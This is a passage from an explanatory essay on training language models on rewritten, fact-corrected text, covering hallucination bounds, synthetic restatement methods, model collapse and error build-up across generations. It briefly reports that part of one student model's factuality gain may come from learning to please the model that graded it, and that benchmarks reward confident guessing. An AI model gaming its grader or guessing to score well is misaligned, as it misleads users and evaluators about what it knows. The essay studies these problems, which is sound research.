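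Correcting the posts clearly worked better than leaving them alone. But none of the final models, even those trained on the corrected posts, gave the right figure of 24 when asked for it. In another version of the experiment, passages gave the right number but still said "arrests for arson". Models trained on these passages repeated the false claim about arrests in 58.3% of their answers. A checker that verified only the numbers would have approved those passages.

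### Meta's attempt to pretrain for accuracy

A full-scale test would mean correcting the facts in a web-sized corpus, training a model on it and comparing that model with one trained on the uncorrected version. Nobody seems to have published such a test. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close, with a method that Meta calls Self-Improving Pretraining.

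For the accuracy experiments, they took a 1.4-billion-parameter model that had already finished pretraining and continued its training like this:

1. The student gets the beginning of a web document and writes 16 versions of the next 128 tokens.
2. A much stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, judges each version for hallucinations, using the original human text as the reference. It also compares the versions for quality.
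3. Training moves the student towards the best version and away from the worst.

The student's average on a group of factuality tests rose from 42.3 to 57.6, compared with only 44.0 after ordinary further training on the same collection of text. Part of this large gain may have come from learning to give answers that GPT-OSS-120B scores highly, because that model also graded most of the tests. On two multiple-choice tests that don't need a model to grade them, the scores rose by less, from 22.4 to 27.7 and from 35.9 to 42.5.

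More importantly, these experiments didn't correct any text. The judge was instructed to assume that the human continuation was accurate. The result shows that feedback on accuracy during pretraining can help, but not that truer text helps.

Tan and colleagues trained models on rewritten text to make them safer. A student trained from scratch on rewritten continuations scored 96.7 on safety tests, against 85.2 for one trained on the originals. So a student can pick up a property that a generator has put into the text. I would be careful about extending this to truth, because a wrong date, unlike offensive language, can't be recognized from the text alone.

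### Why a model trained on true text still makes things up

Even a perfect corpus would not stop a model from guessing at facts it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked a leading open model to give Adam Kalai's date of birth only if it knew it. On three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

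Their main result on such facts extends an earlier one by Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. It rests on several assumptions:

- The facts are arbitrary, so nothing else in the text helps to predict them.
- Every statement in the training text is true.
- The training text is a random sample from a larger pool of statements, and the questions people later ask come from the same pool.

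The result also depends on how well calibrated the model is. Calibration usually means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The result uses a weaker sense, in which statements the model considers likely make up about the same share of its output as of real text. Ordinary pretraining pushes a model towards this, because if the two shares differed, scaling some of the model's probabilities up or down would improve its predictions.

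Let N be the number of training statements of the relevant kind, and let s, the singleton rate, be the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by N. Let E be the number of possible wrong answers to each question and δ the model's departure from calibration. Then, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

If a corpus contains 100 million correct statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, the singleton rate is 20%. Each person has 364 possible wrong dates, so the second term is about 0.5%, and the third is about 1.5%. A perfectly calibrated model will therefore give a false birthday at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep its errors to about 20% in this case, so the bound is nearly exact. The bound is useless for small corpora, because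 with only 10,000 statements the third term is about 90%.

The intuition comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If one in five entries in a long list of birthdays is for someone who appears only once, then about one in five new entries will probably be for someone not yet on the list. The model has no information about that person's birthday. But it has learned to write like its training text, which states birthdays plainly, so it states one too and is nearly always wrong.

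The errors are therefore mostly about facts that the corpus leaves out. The number of facts that appear only once indicates how many others are missing. *Innovation* (2026), a follow-up to the 2023 paper, describes the hallucination rate of a calibrated model as roughly equal to this "missing mass". Correcting the text doesn't reduce the missing mass. A strict verifier could even increase it, because rejecting obscure claims it can't confirm would remove many true ones, and the model would then have to guess at those too.

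Kalai and colleagues point out that hallucination is still not inevitable, since a program with a fixed database and a calculator could answer the questions those cover and otherwise say "I don't know". The bound doesn't apply to such a program because it is not calibrated in their sense. The bound is about base models, which have been through pretraining only. Training text can also contain admissions of ignorance, which don't count as singletons. The developer of a truth-seeking corpus could presumably have the generator write "no reliable record of her birthday survives" where that is true, instead of leaving a gap.

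Models can also make errors when they have the facts. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave models descriptions that fitted two scientists, plus one fact that ruled out one of them. In their illustration, a model must choose between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, and is told that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. The model may still answer Einstein, because his name appears so often with relativity. Over 2,925 questions, error rates for eight setups from four leading developers ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Models made many of these errors even when they could correctly answer separate questions about the relevant facts. If Hu and colleagues are right about the cause, a model trained on a perfectly accurate corpus would make the same kind of error, since accurate text also often mentions Einstein when it discusses relativity.

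### Can repetition in many forms make rare facts stick?

Synthetic text can help a student model learn facts that are in the corpus but that it would otherwise fail to learn. According to *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024), a model needs hundreds to thousands of varied statements of a fact to learn it. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) credits the finding that paraphrases help to Allen-Zhu and Li, who ran the experiment with junk biographies. A model that sees the same passage too many times can memorise the wording without being able to use the fact, while varied restatement helps it answer new questions.

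In Active Reading, the generator first lists ways to study a document, such as a timeline for a history article or analogies for a scientific one. It then writes new text following each plan. Lin and colleagues tested this with an eight-billion-parameter model and 3,449 obscure questions, each answered in a Wikipedia article. They generated about 4 billion words with each synthetic method.

| What the model trained on | Questions answered correctly |
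|---|---|
| No further training | 7.4% |
| The articles themselves, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active Reading | 66.3% |
| No further training, but the article supplied with each question | 65.9% |

The model trained with Active Reading did as well from memory as the original model did when given the article, probably because its training text was varied. The generated questions covered slightly more of the tested answers than the Active Reading text did, but their wording was much more repetitive.

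EntiGraph, which generates text about the connections between people and ideas in a document, gives similar evidence. Training on this text raised the model's score by about 17 percentage points, which is 80% of the gain Yang and colleagues got by letting the original model search the documents while it answered. Training on the raw documents made the model worse. When the researchers asked for more detailed summaries from memory, the model trained on raw documents mostly added false claims, while the EntiGraph model added true, important claims and only a few false ones. Restating documents in varied ways therefore seems to reduce false claims as well as improve recall, at least for the documents covered.

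It gets harder with more documents. When Lin and colleagues expanded the set of articles 16-fold, still under 2% of Wikipedia, accuracy on the original questions fell sharply. They recovered it by raising the learning rate and mixing in a lot of ordinary pretraining text. They trained their largest model, WikiExpert, on a trillion tokens generated from 6 million Wikipedia articles and another trillion tokens of ordinary text. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, it scored 23.5%, compared with 7.3% for the model it started from and 17.1% for a model with 405 billion parameters. That is impressive for its size, but it still failed more than three-quarters of the questions, even though Wikipedia contains many of the answers.

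*Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025) found in controlled experiments that presenting facts in more varied contexts delayed learning. Whether the added variety helped the model use those facts in unfamiliar contexts depended on how the contexts were built, and sometimes on how long training lasted.

Repeating facts doesn't get round the theorem either. If a generator restates every fact a thousand times, no fact appears only once, so the singleton rate of the new corpus is zero. But the formula doesn't apply to the rewritten statements, because they are no longer a random sample. People who were missing from the original text are still missing from the new corpus, so the model still has no information about their birthdays.

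These methods teach errors just as well as facts. WikiExpert's generated text averages about 167,000 tokens per article. The wrong year in the Wikipedia table that dates a dukedom 23 years too early could end up in a timeline, a quiz and a comparison with other dukes, and the student would learn it thoroughly. Tian and Rizoiu's false capitals are an extreme case, with 1,000 restatements of each falsehood. If a developer plans to restate every claim many times, a mistake in the source text does far more damage than it would on an ordinary web page, so it makes sense to do most of the checking on the source before generating anything.

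### Why models guess

Even if a model can tell after pretraining which facts it is unsure of, later training may still teach it to guess, because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of an answer gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined are scored this way. Developers choose and tune their models to do well on such tests, and nothing in the corpus changes that incentive.

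They propose that each question should state how sure the model needs to be. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability c then expects

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if c is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs 9 points, so a model that is 60% sure would lose 3 points on average by answering. It does better to abstain. Under ordinary grading the same guess would be worth 0.6 points.

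Lin and colleagues, like most researchers, report only the share of correct answers, which doesn't distinguish an answer of "I don't know" from an invented one. Some of their less successful models did give invented answers. When asked who won an engineering award in 2010, one named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in a different year.

### What a fair test would look like

A fair test would train two students on two rewrites of the same documents, made by the same generator in the same formats. One rewrite would keep every claim in the source, including the false ones, and the other would correct the errors. The students would be alike in size, training method and number of tokens. Comparing the corrected corpus with web text would be unfair, because rewriting can raise scores even when it corrects nothing. Each student should also be trained several times with different random seeds. Tian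 and Rizoiu did something similar when they trained a second truthful model and measured how much two models disagree when neither has learned anything false.

People should choose the test questions and check the answers before anyone generates either corpus, using records that the generator and verifier won't see. The exact questions must stay out of the training text. Some questions should cover facts that the web pages got wrong and the corrected corpus got right, since any benefit should appear there. Others should cover true claims that the verifier might wrongly change or delete. The rest should cover facts that neither corpus contains, for which the best answer is "I don't know".

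The results need more than one number. Here are invented scores for two students on 1,000 questions:

| Student trained on | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected rewrite | 400 | 500 | 100 | 44% |
| Corrected rewrite | 380 | 120 | 500 | 76% |

An ordinary benchmark would rank the first student higher, by 40% to 38%, but most people would rather use the second. Subtracting one point for each wrong answer gives the first student a score of −100 and the second a score of 260.

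Calibration, this time in the usual sense, needs its own measurement. When a student model assigns 90% confidence to a group of answers, about 90% of them should be right. A student that made fewer mistakes than another but assigned full confidence to every answer might be more dangerous, because users would have no warning of its remaining mistakes.

The test should also include tasks that use the facts indirectly, such as writing a briefing or making a decision, because direct questions missed much of the damage in Tian and Rizoiu's experiments. General benchmarks would be even less useful. When the researchers taught a nine-billion-parameter model false capitals, it scored only 0.31 points lower on a broad knowledge test than a matching model taught the truth, and that gap could easily be due to chance.

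Finally, the researchers should give both students the same post-training, the later stages that turn a base model into a chatbot, and test them again. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training already reduces some errors learned from bad text, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. If the gap between the students then disappeared, the developer could have saved the cost of correcting the corpus.

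None of this is very expensive. Niwa and colleagues paid $7.50 a claim, and at that rate checking 5,000 questions would cost $37,500. With that many questions, chance would rarely shift the difference in accuracy by more than about two percentage points. Kang and colleagues trained about a thousand models, and a few dozen like those would be enough for a first answer, although the result might not hold for much larger models.

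## What happens when models learn from models, generation after generation?

The test at the end of the previous section compares two students that each learn from generated text once. A developer who liked the result would probably use the better student to write the corpus for the next model. Each pass can lose or distort information, and the next model learns from what is left. Repeating this can lead to model collapse, the deterioration Karpathy warned about.

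### The experiment that made the idea famous

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, brought the idea to a wide audience. The paper distinguishes two stages. In early collapse, a model loses the rare cases in the tails of the data. In late collapse, its output varies much less and has little resemblance to the original data.

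Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They trained it further on a set of Wikipedia articles, then split the same articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, had it write another, and repeated the process.

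They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On real Wikipedia text, OPT-125m scored 115 before the extra training and 34 after it. In one version of the experiment, later generations saw none of the original articles, and the paper reports a loss in performance of "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". In another version, each generation also trained on a random tenth of the original data, and performance degraded only slightly. The models in the second version also trained for twice as long, so the original data may not explain all of the difference.

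The models' text became false well before it stopped making sense. The researchers gave each generation a passage about medieval church towers to continue. The first model wrote about architecture but dated an 18th-century church to the late 19th century. The next put a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. By the fifth generation the text had become a list of languages, and by the ninth it was about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

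The set-up was harsh because the models generated text by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so discards unusual wording. The average scores were also less alarming than the jackrabbit example. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that in the 2023 version of the paper, the error rose at first, then fell back and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

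### Why a bell curve narrows

The mechanism is easiest to see in a model much simpler than a language model. Suppose the model is a bell curve for the ages of people who climb Everest, with a mean of 38 and a standard deviation of 10 years (both numbers are invented). Each generation draws n ages from the current curve, fits a new curve to them and discards the old one.

Let σ² be the variance of the current curve, which is the average squared distance of an age from the true centre. The new fit doesn't know the true centre, so it measures distances from the average of its own n ages. That average is always at least as close to those ages as the true centre is, which makes the ages look less spread out than they are. The expected shortfall is the squared distance between the two centres, which averages σ²/n. So

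expected new variance = σ² − σ²/n = σ²(1 − 1/n).

With n = 100, each round removes 1% of the variance on average. After 100 rounds 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, is left, and the standard deviation has fallen from 10 years to about 6. Extreme ages disappear much faster. In the original curve, about one climber in 740 is over 68. With the same centre, the narrower curve would put about one in three million over 68. But the centre also moves, and after 100 rounds it is typically about 8 years from where it started.

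Statisticians often estimate a variance by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which removes the bias, so the expected variance no longer shrinks. But Shumailov and colleagues proved that the curve still narrows to nothing. In a few chains of models it keeps widening, which holds the average up, while in nearly all the others it shrinks. Ott (2025) proves in *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis from Munich, that this kind of collapse is almost certain unless the datasets grow fast enough or the old data stay in use. In the Everest example, with the original formula, sample sizes of 100, 400, 900 and so on would preserve about 98% of the variance forever. Sample sizes of 100, 200, 300 and so on would eventually lose all of it, although 95% would remain after 100 rounds.

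### How a rare fact disappears

Facts are lost in a similar way. Imagine a corpus of a thousand documents, one of which names the climber who helped carry supplies to the last camp in 1953. Suppose the model trained on it is ideal and mentions every fact exactly as often as the corpus did. It now writes a thousand new documents. The chance that none of them names the climber is

(1 − 1/1,000)<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 37%.

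If that happens, a model trained only on the new documents never sees the name, and neither does any later model unless someone brings in text from outside. If the name survives, it has to get through the same lottery again in the next round. More common facts last longer, but they aren't safe either:

| Documents per thousand with the fact | Chance it is gone after 1 round | Chance it is gone after 10 rounds |
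|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% |
| 3 | 5% | 60% |
| 10 | Less than 0.01% | 18% |

A bigger corpus doesn't protect the rarest facts, because a fact's chance of being lost depends on how many of the new documents are expected to mention it. If that number is one, the chance is 37% whether the corpus has a thousand documents or a trillion. In the previous section's birthday example, a fifth of the statements were the only mention of somebody's birthday. An ideal generator writing a new corpus of the same size would lose more than a third of those in one round. Real generators probably lose more, because developers often set them to favour likely words. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, note that such settings remove rare material from the text the next model trains on.

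Schaeffer and colleagues use the same kind of model to argue that there is little to fear. They calculate that the number of rounds until only one item is left grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. Since the world has about a quadrillion tokens of public text, they conclude that humanity could train trillions of AI models before noticing the onset of collapse. Their calculation is a good argument against total collapse, but their conclusion about onset seems wrong, because the model they use loses 37% of its rarest facts in the first round.

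### Keeping the old data

These calculations all assume that each generation's output replaces everything before it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens if the data accumulate instead, so that each model trains on the original data plus everything earlier models have written.

They could work out the answer exactly for linear regression, where a model fits a straight-line formula to noisy data. The fitted formula then labels a new batch of data, with fresh noise added, for the next model. Let d be the number of inputs to the formula, T the number of data points in each batch, σ² the variance of the noise and r the number of rounds. If each batch replaces the last, the error on real data is

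σ²d/(T − d − 1) × r.

If the batches accumulate, it is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/r²),

and the sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The batch added in round r makes up only 1/r of the data, so its noise shifts the fit by 1/r as much. The error is squared, which turns this into 1/r², and those terms add up to a finite number.

The researchers also considered a developer who throws away the old data but generates a larger synthetic set each round, to match the size of the accumulated one. Setting the first round's error to 1, the three policies compare like this:

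| Rounds | Replace | Replace with ever larger sets | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The results in the last column are reassuring about safety but not about usefulness. After 100 rounds, the developer has 100 times as much data, but the error is 63% higher than at the start. If the extra data had been real, the error would have fallen to about a hundredth of its starting value. In this model, the developer would have done better to ignore the synthetic data.

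*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the analysis beyond linear regression. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) shows that accumulation prevents collapse under standard statistical assumptions, even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. Without those assumptions, the paper constructs cases, which it describes as artificial, where collapse happens arbitrarily fast despite accumulation.

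Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models from scratch, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the previous generation's, every model got steadily worse. By the eighth round, the largest was producing phrases such as "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When the stories accumulated, the models stayed as good as the first or got slightly better. However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories for kindergarten-age readers, so there were few rare facts to lose.

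An experiment with pictures of faces is more relevant to an encyclopedia. The error rose much more slowly when data accumulated than when it was replaced, and the generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender. But the models no longer seemed to produce glasses or accessories, a loss that a developer could easily have missed by watching only the average error.

### Fixed budgets, and how much real text is enough

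A practical problem with accumulation is that each model has to train on more data than the last. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, therefore compared it with a third method, in which all the data stay available but each model trains on a fixed-size random sample. For the bell curve, they proved that accumulation keeps a fraction sin(π/√n)/(π/√n) of the variance, however long it goes on. With n = 100 that is about 98%, whereas replacement would leave 37% after 100 rounds and eventually nothing.

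The fixed-size selection gave a result between the other two. In the preprint, its error typically levelled off. *Collapse or Thrive* (2025), the published version, makes the weaker claim of "slow and gradual rather than explosive degradation". This result matters most for large developers, because they choose their training text from a much bigger pool.

They also mixed real and synthetic examples in different amounts to train Gemma 2 2B, a two-billion-parameter Google model, to follow instructions. With about a thousand real examples or fewer, a modest amount of synthetic data helped. With plenty of real examples, adding synthetic ones almost always made the model worse. In some cases, a dataset of only real examples beat a mixture that contained ten times as many real examples. The generator in these tests was a model of the same kind, and nobody checked the quality of its output, so a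 strong generator with a good source document might well do better.

### Can a little synthetic text stop progress?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a much gloomier conclusion. They argue that even one synthetic example per thousand can eventually stop a model from improving as its training set grows. In the simplest case, the error on real data is approximately

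σ²d/N + p²c²,

where N is the total amount of data, p is the synthetic share and c² measures how far the generator's rule is from the true one. The first term shrinks as the developer adds data. The second doesn't, so it sets a floor that no amount of data can get below.

The result depends on these assumptions:

- The model is a linear formula or a highly simplified neural network.
- The synthetic share stays the same as the dataset grows.
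- The generator follows a wrong rule consistently, so its mistakes don't average out.
- Nobody tells the model which examples are synthetic.

The third assumption is realistic, as Krestnikov's experiments in the previous section suggest. But the floor depends on the square of the synthetic share, so a small share produces a very low floor. If σ² and c² are both 1, the two terms are equal at four data points per input when half the dataset is synthetic, at 100 when one example in ten is synthetic, and at a million when one in a thousand is. "As little as one in a thousand" is mathematically correct, but a developer might never have enough data to notice the floor.

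Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of children's stories and synthetic copies. Moderate amounts of synthetic text delayed the improvement that more data normally brings. The researchers expected the curves to flatten eventually, but the experiment didn't show this. Kang and colleagues found no such degradation in a single round when they mixed rephrased text with web text.

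The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error grows without limit over many rounds, while the other group asks whether it keeps falling as data are added. In the accumulation formula above, the error stays bounded but does not fall, which is consistent with both groups' findings.

### Eight meanings of one term

Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Under three of them, collapse means that the error rises catastrophically, rises at all, or grows without limit. Under four others, it means that variety shrinks to nothing, distinct groups in the data merge or vanish, rare cases disappear, or models start to produce things the original data never contained. The last defines collapse as a change in how much a model gains from more data. Two groups of researchers looked at the same graph, in which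 the error doubled and then levelled off, and disagreed about whether collapse had happened or been avoided.

They predict that error in leading models won't grow catastrophically or without limit, because developers keep their old data and add to it. They expect rare data to be lost, but say it is unclear how much and how quickly. Schaeffer and Kazdan also worked on the papers that made the case for accumulation, so they are not neutral, but the complaint about definitions is hard to dispute.

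The dispute mostly leaves out a further problem with applying these definitions to a corpus generated for truth. Nearly all these studies treat the original data as the truth and count any departure from it as error, but a corrected corpus is supposed to depart from the original. If a thousand web pages give a wrong date and the generator fixes it, a model trained on the result will be worse at predicting those pages, and by most of the eight definitions it will have moved towards collapse. A developer would have to measure separately whether the text that disappeared was false or merely rare.

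### What goes first?

*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) recounts that some recent papers use the term knowledge collapse for a continuous narrowing of ideas. The danger for a corpus built for accuracy is that its prose could stay fluent while its facts became fewer or less reliable. The church-tower example looks like this in its early generations, but it is one passage from a very weak model.

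Better evidence about language itself comes from *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), which compares collapse with the way human languages change as each generation learns from the one before. The paper builds on a theorem about chains of ideal learners, each of which learns only from the previous one's output. According to the theorem, what the chain transmits in the long run reflects the learners' built-in expectations and no longer depends on the data it started from.

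The researchers ran two seven-billion-parameter models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, through ten generations. Each generation wrote 50,000 passages, and the next one trained on them. The researchers restarted from the same original model every time, so that damage could pass between generations only through the text. Rare constructions disappeared before common ones, at rates that closely matched data on how people regularise language. Verb forms became more regular in English, German and Turkish, a change like "dreamt" giving way to "dreamed". Constructions that depend on context disappeared before purely grammatical ones.

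Guo and colleagues scored how systematically sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. The score rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. A developer who tested only the first three generations would have concluded that training on model output was improving the language. The same rise and fall occurred when they started from artificially regular text, so the early rise wasn't just the result of models making irregular data more regular. The score stayed up only when they selected the passages that did best on comprehension tasks, not when they kept a random 70%.

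### Models that learn from each other

In practice, a model rarely learns only from its own predecessors. The web contains text from many companies' chatbots, and developers often use another company's model to generate training data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents this as a network, with an arrow from each model to every model that trains on its output. A source is stable if it never changes, as with real data or a model that nobody retrains.

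They prove that collapse depends on where each model gets its data. A model that trains only on its own output, round after round, collapses. So does a model that learns from it, even if that second model also gets data from a stable source, as in one of their examples. If all of a model's sources lead back to something stable, directly or through other models, its errors stay under control however many rounds it goes through.

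The proofs cover linear regression and some related methods, and they use a fairly strict definition of collapse, which is an error much larger than the same amount of real data would have produced. But the practical advice seems sound. Besides including some real text, a developer needs to know what its generators learned from, which is difficult when the generator belongs to another company. An earlier paper by Vu and colleagues, which Wu and colleagues summarise, studied the case where every model learns from all the others. It suggested that this could make the models perform better but would also make them more alike.

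### How much of the web have models already written?

A developer that never generates training text will still collect machine-written text from the web. In a widely quoted estimate from October 2025, the search-marketing company Graphite ran 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl through a commercial detector and concluded that by late 2024 about half of newly published articles were mainly machine-written. Sun and colleagues (2025) estimated that up to 40% of content on popular sites such as Quora was machine-written.

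Graphite tested its detector too. It wrongly flagged 4.2% of articles published before ChatGPT existed, and it missed 0.6% of articles that the company had generated with GPT-4o. If a share t of articles is really machine-written, the detector will flag

0.994t + 0.042(1 − t).

Setting this equal to 50% gives t = 48%, so errors of that size hardly change the estimate. They matter much more where machine-written text is rare. On a site where 3% of articles were machine-written, the detector would flag about 7% of articles, and more than half of the flags would be wrong.

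The bigger uncertainty is whether those error rates still apply. GPT-4o is an old model, and a detector that recognises its articles may miss text from newer models or articles that a person has edited. Graphite also counted articles rather than words, and only new articles. Decades of older pages remain online, so a whole web archive has a smaller share of machine-written text than last month's articles do, though that share grows every year.

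### Which of these conditions do developers meet?

The most alarming results come from conditions that large developers mostly avoid:

| Condition in the worst cases | Usual practice |
|---|---|
| Each round deletes all earlier data | Developers keep old web archives and reuse them |
| The training set never grows | Meta went from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3 |
| The generator writes without a source | Much synthetic text rephrases real pages |
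| All the output goes into training | Developers filter web text heavily, and often synthetic text too |

Rephrasing is probably the most important difference. In the calculations above, a fact survives only if the generator happens to mention it. A generator that rephrases web pages one at a time is given every fact on them, including those that appear only once, and only has to keep them. Rewrites made from the original pages also don't carry over the losses of earlier rewrites.

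Other trends raise the risk of degradation. Good human text is running short, so developers can't keep growing their datasets tenfold with real data. The share of real data in training sets is already falling, to perhaps half for models such as K2-Horizon and Arcee's Trinity. Developers also train on a selection from all the data they have, and Kazdan and colleagues saw slow degradation in that setting.

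Musk's plan for Grok would be closer to replacement than ordinary practice is, since he did not mention also training on the original texts. Suppose each new version of Grok rewrote the previous version's corpus and deleted 5% of the true claims, the rate assumed in the earlier verifier example. After ten rewrites, about 60% of the true claims that appeared in only one document would be left, if each version made different mistakes. If every version rejected the same true claims, most of the loss would come in the first rewrite.

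Starting each rewrite from the original pages would avoid most of this compounding, and storing them costs little compared with training. Originals from before late 2022 are especially valuable because they contain almost no chatbot text. Shumailov and colleagues expect this to favor companies that collected their data early. But an archive from 2022 doesn't cover later events, so developers still need new reports from people who were there.

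## Do factual errors build up, and does checking stop them?

The calculations about model collapse mostly concern what disappears, such as the name of a climber whom only one document mentions. But a corpus can also keep all its variety and become steadily less true, which measures of variety don't detect. If each rewrite gets a few dates wrong, the corpus will still include every climber after ten rewrites, but it will give the wrong year of death for a growing number of them.

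### When does rewriting make a corpus worse?

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows what to expect. In each round, a generator rewrites the whole corpus. It corrects a share c of the false claims and makes a share a of the true ones false. If a share e of the claims is false before the round, the share afterwards is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)a.

The rate stops changing once the generator creates as many errors as it corrects. That happens when ec = (1 − e)a, which gives

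e = a/(a + c).

Rewriting helps a corpus that starts above this level and harms one that starts below it. The table assumes that the generator makes 1% of true claims false in each round:

| False claims corrected per round | False at the start | After 1 round | After 5 | After 10 | Settles near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8.9% | 6.4% | 5.3% | 4.8% |
| 20% | 1% | 1.8% | 3.6% | 4.4% | 4.8% |
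| 50% | 10% | 5.9% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 1% | 1.5% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

So the same generator could make an error-filled website more accurate and a good encyclopedia less accurate. Checkers found 3.3% of facts contradicted in Wikipedia's English edition. If that share of Wikipedia's facts were false, the generator that corrects 20% of errors would make it less accurate, while the one that corrects 50% would make it more accurate.

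New errors are the harder problem. A generator that corrected every existing mistake would still leave about 1% of claims false, because it would introduce that many new ones in the same round. For the error rate to fall to 0.1%, a generator that corrected half the existing errors each round could make only about one true claim in 2,000 false. For comparison, about one factual sentence in 18 in Yang's EntiGraph sample had no support in its source, although some of those sentences may have been true.

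The formula treats all claims alike, but a generator probably introduces more errors into claims about obscure people than into claims about famous ones, and corrects fewer. If a were 5% and c were 10% for claims about obscure people, their error rate would settle at 33%. The formula also gives every false claim the same chance of correction in each round, but a generator that misses an error once will probably miss it again. It keeps a and c fixed, although the next generator might be a better model, or might have learned the corpus's mistakes and so be worse at spotting them. It also ignores the further falsehoods that a generator can derive from a false claim.

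As with the loss of rare facts, starting each rewrite from the original pages would avoid most of this build-up.

### Errors already in circulation

Something like this loop already exists on the open web, where people publish what models write and developers collect it to train more models. The loop seems most advanced in languages with few speakers. According to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*, volunteers on four African-language editions of Wikipedia estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences included text made this way.

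Translation models learn these languages largely from Wikipedia. In 2020 it supplied an estimated half or more of the training data for some models that translate Malagasy, Yoruba and Shona. In 2022 a German team found that it was the only easily accessible online source for 27 languages. When people write Wikipedia articles with translation software, developers may therefore train later versions of that software on its own output. If almost no readers of an edition correct its mistakes, c is close to zero, and under the formula the error rate would not settle at a low level.

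The evidence for the loop is still incomplete. The percentages are estimates, and MIT Technology Review acknowledges there is no perfect data on the scale of the problem. Many of the mistakes are in grammar, not fact, though a badly translated sentence can easily be false. *“AI” translations are ruining Wikipedia* (Holwerda, March 2026) quoted a 404 Media report that AI translations had added hallucinations to articles. Wikipedia's editors responded by restricting some of the contributors paid to make the translations.

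Removing low-quality text from a corpus may do little harm to a model's performance. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) tested automatic filters on Wikipedia's language editions and found that models trained on the filtered text often did as well as those trained on the full text, and sometimes better. But such filters are better suited to removing garbled text than fluent sentences that are false.

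A single phrase provides a more detailed case. "Vegetative electron microscopy" means nothing, but by April 2025 it had appeared in 22 scientific papers. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, trace it to two unrelated accidents. When someone digitised two papers from the 1950s, the software joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. Decades later, two papers by Iranian scientists used the phrase in English, apparently because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. (Scanning electron microscopy is a standard technique.)

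The researchers gave models snippets of the original papers to complete, to see which had learned the phrase. GPT-3 consistently produced it, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, released four years after GPT-3, still produced it. Common Crawl was the most likely source.

Human checking did not reliably stop it either. Retraction Watch (2025) reported that Springer Nature had retracted one paper containing the phrase but that Elsevier defended another, about bacterial cellulose made from date syrup. The Elsevier journal's editor-in-chief accepted the wording as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". Elsevier later issued a correction.

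The tests show that an error from the scientific literature got into language models and survived several generations of them. None of this proves that a model wrote the phrase into any particular paper, because fraudulent authors copy from each other and the same mistranslation could have happened many times. The error would be hard to remove because, as Snoswell and colleagues point out, a filter that deleted every page with the phrase would also delete the articles explaining that it is nonsense.

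### How good does a verifier have to be?

The obvious remedy is to check generated text before any model trains on it, but the best automatic checkers still pass about a fifth of unsupported claims. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions under which an imperfect verifier is good enough.

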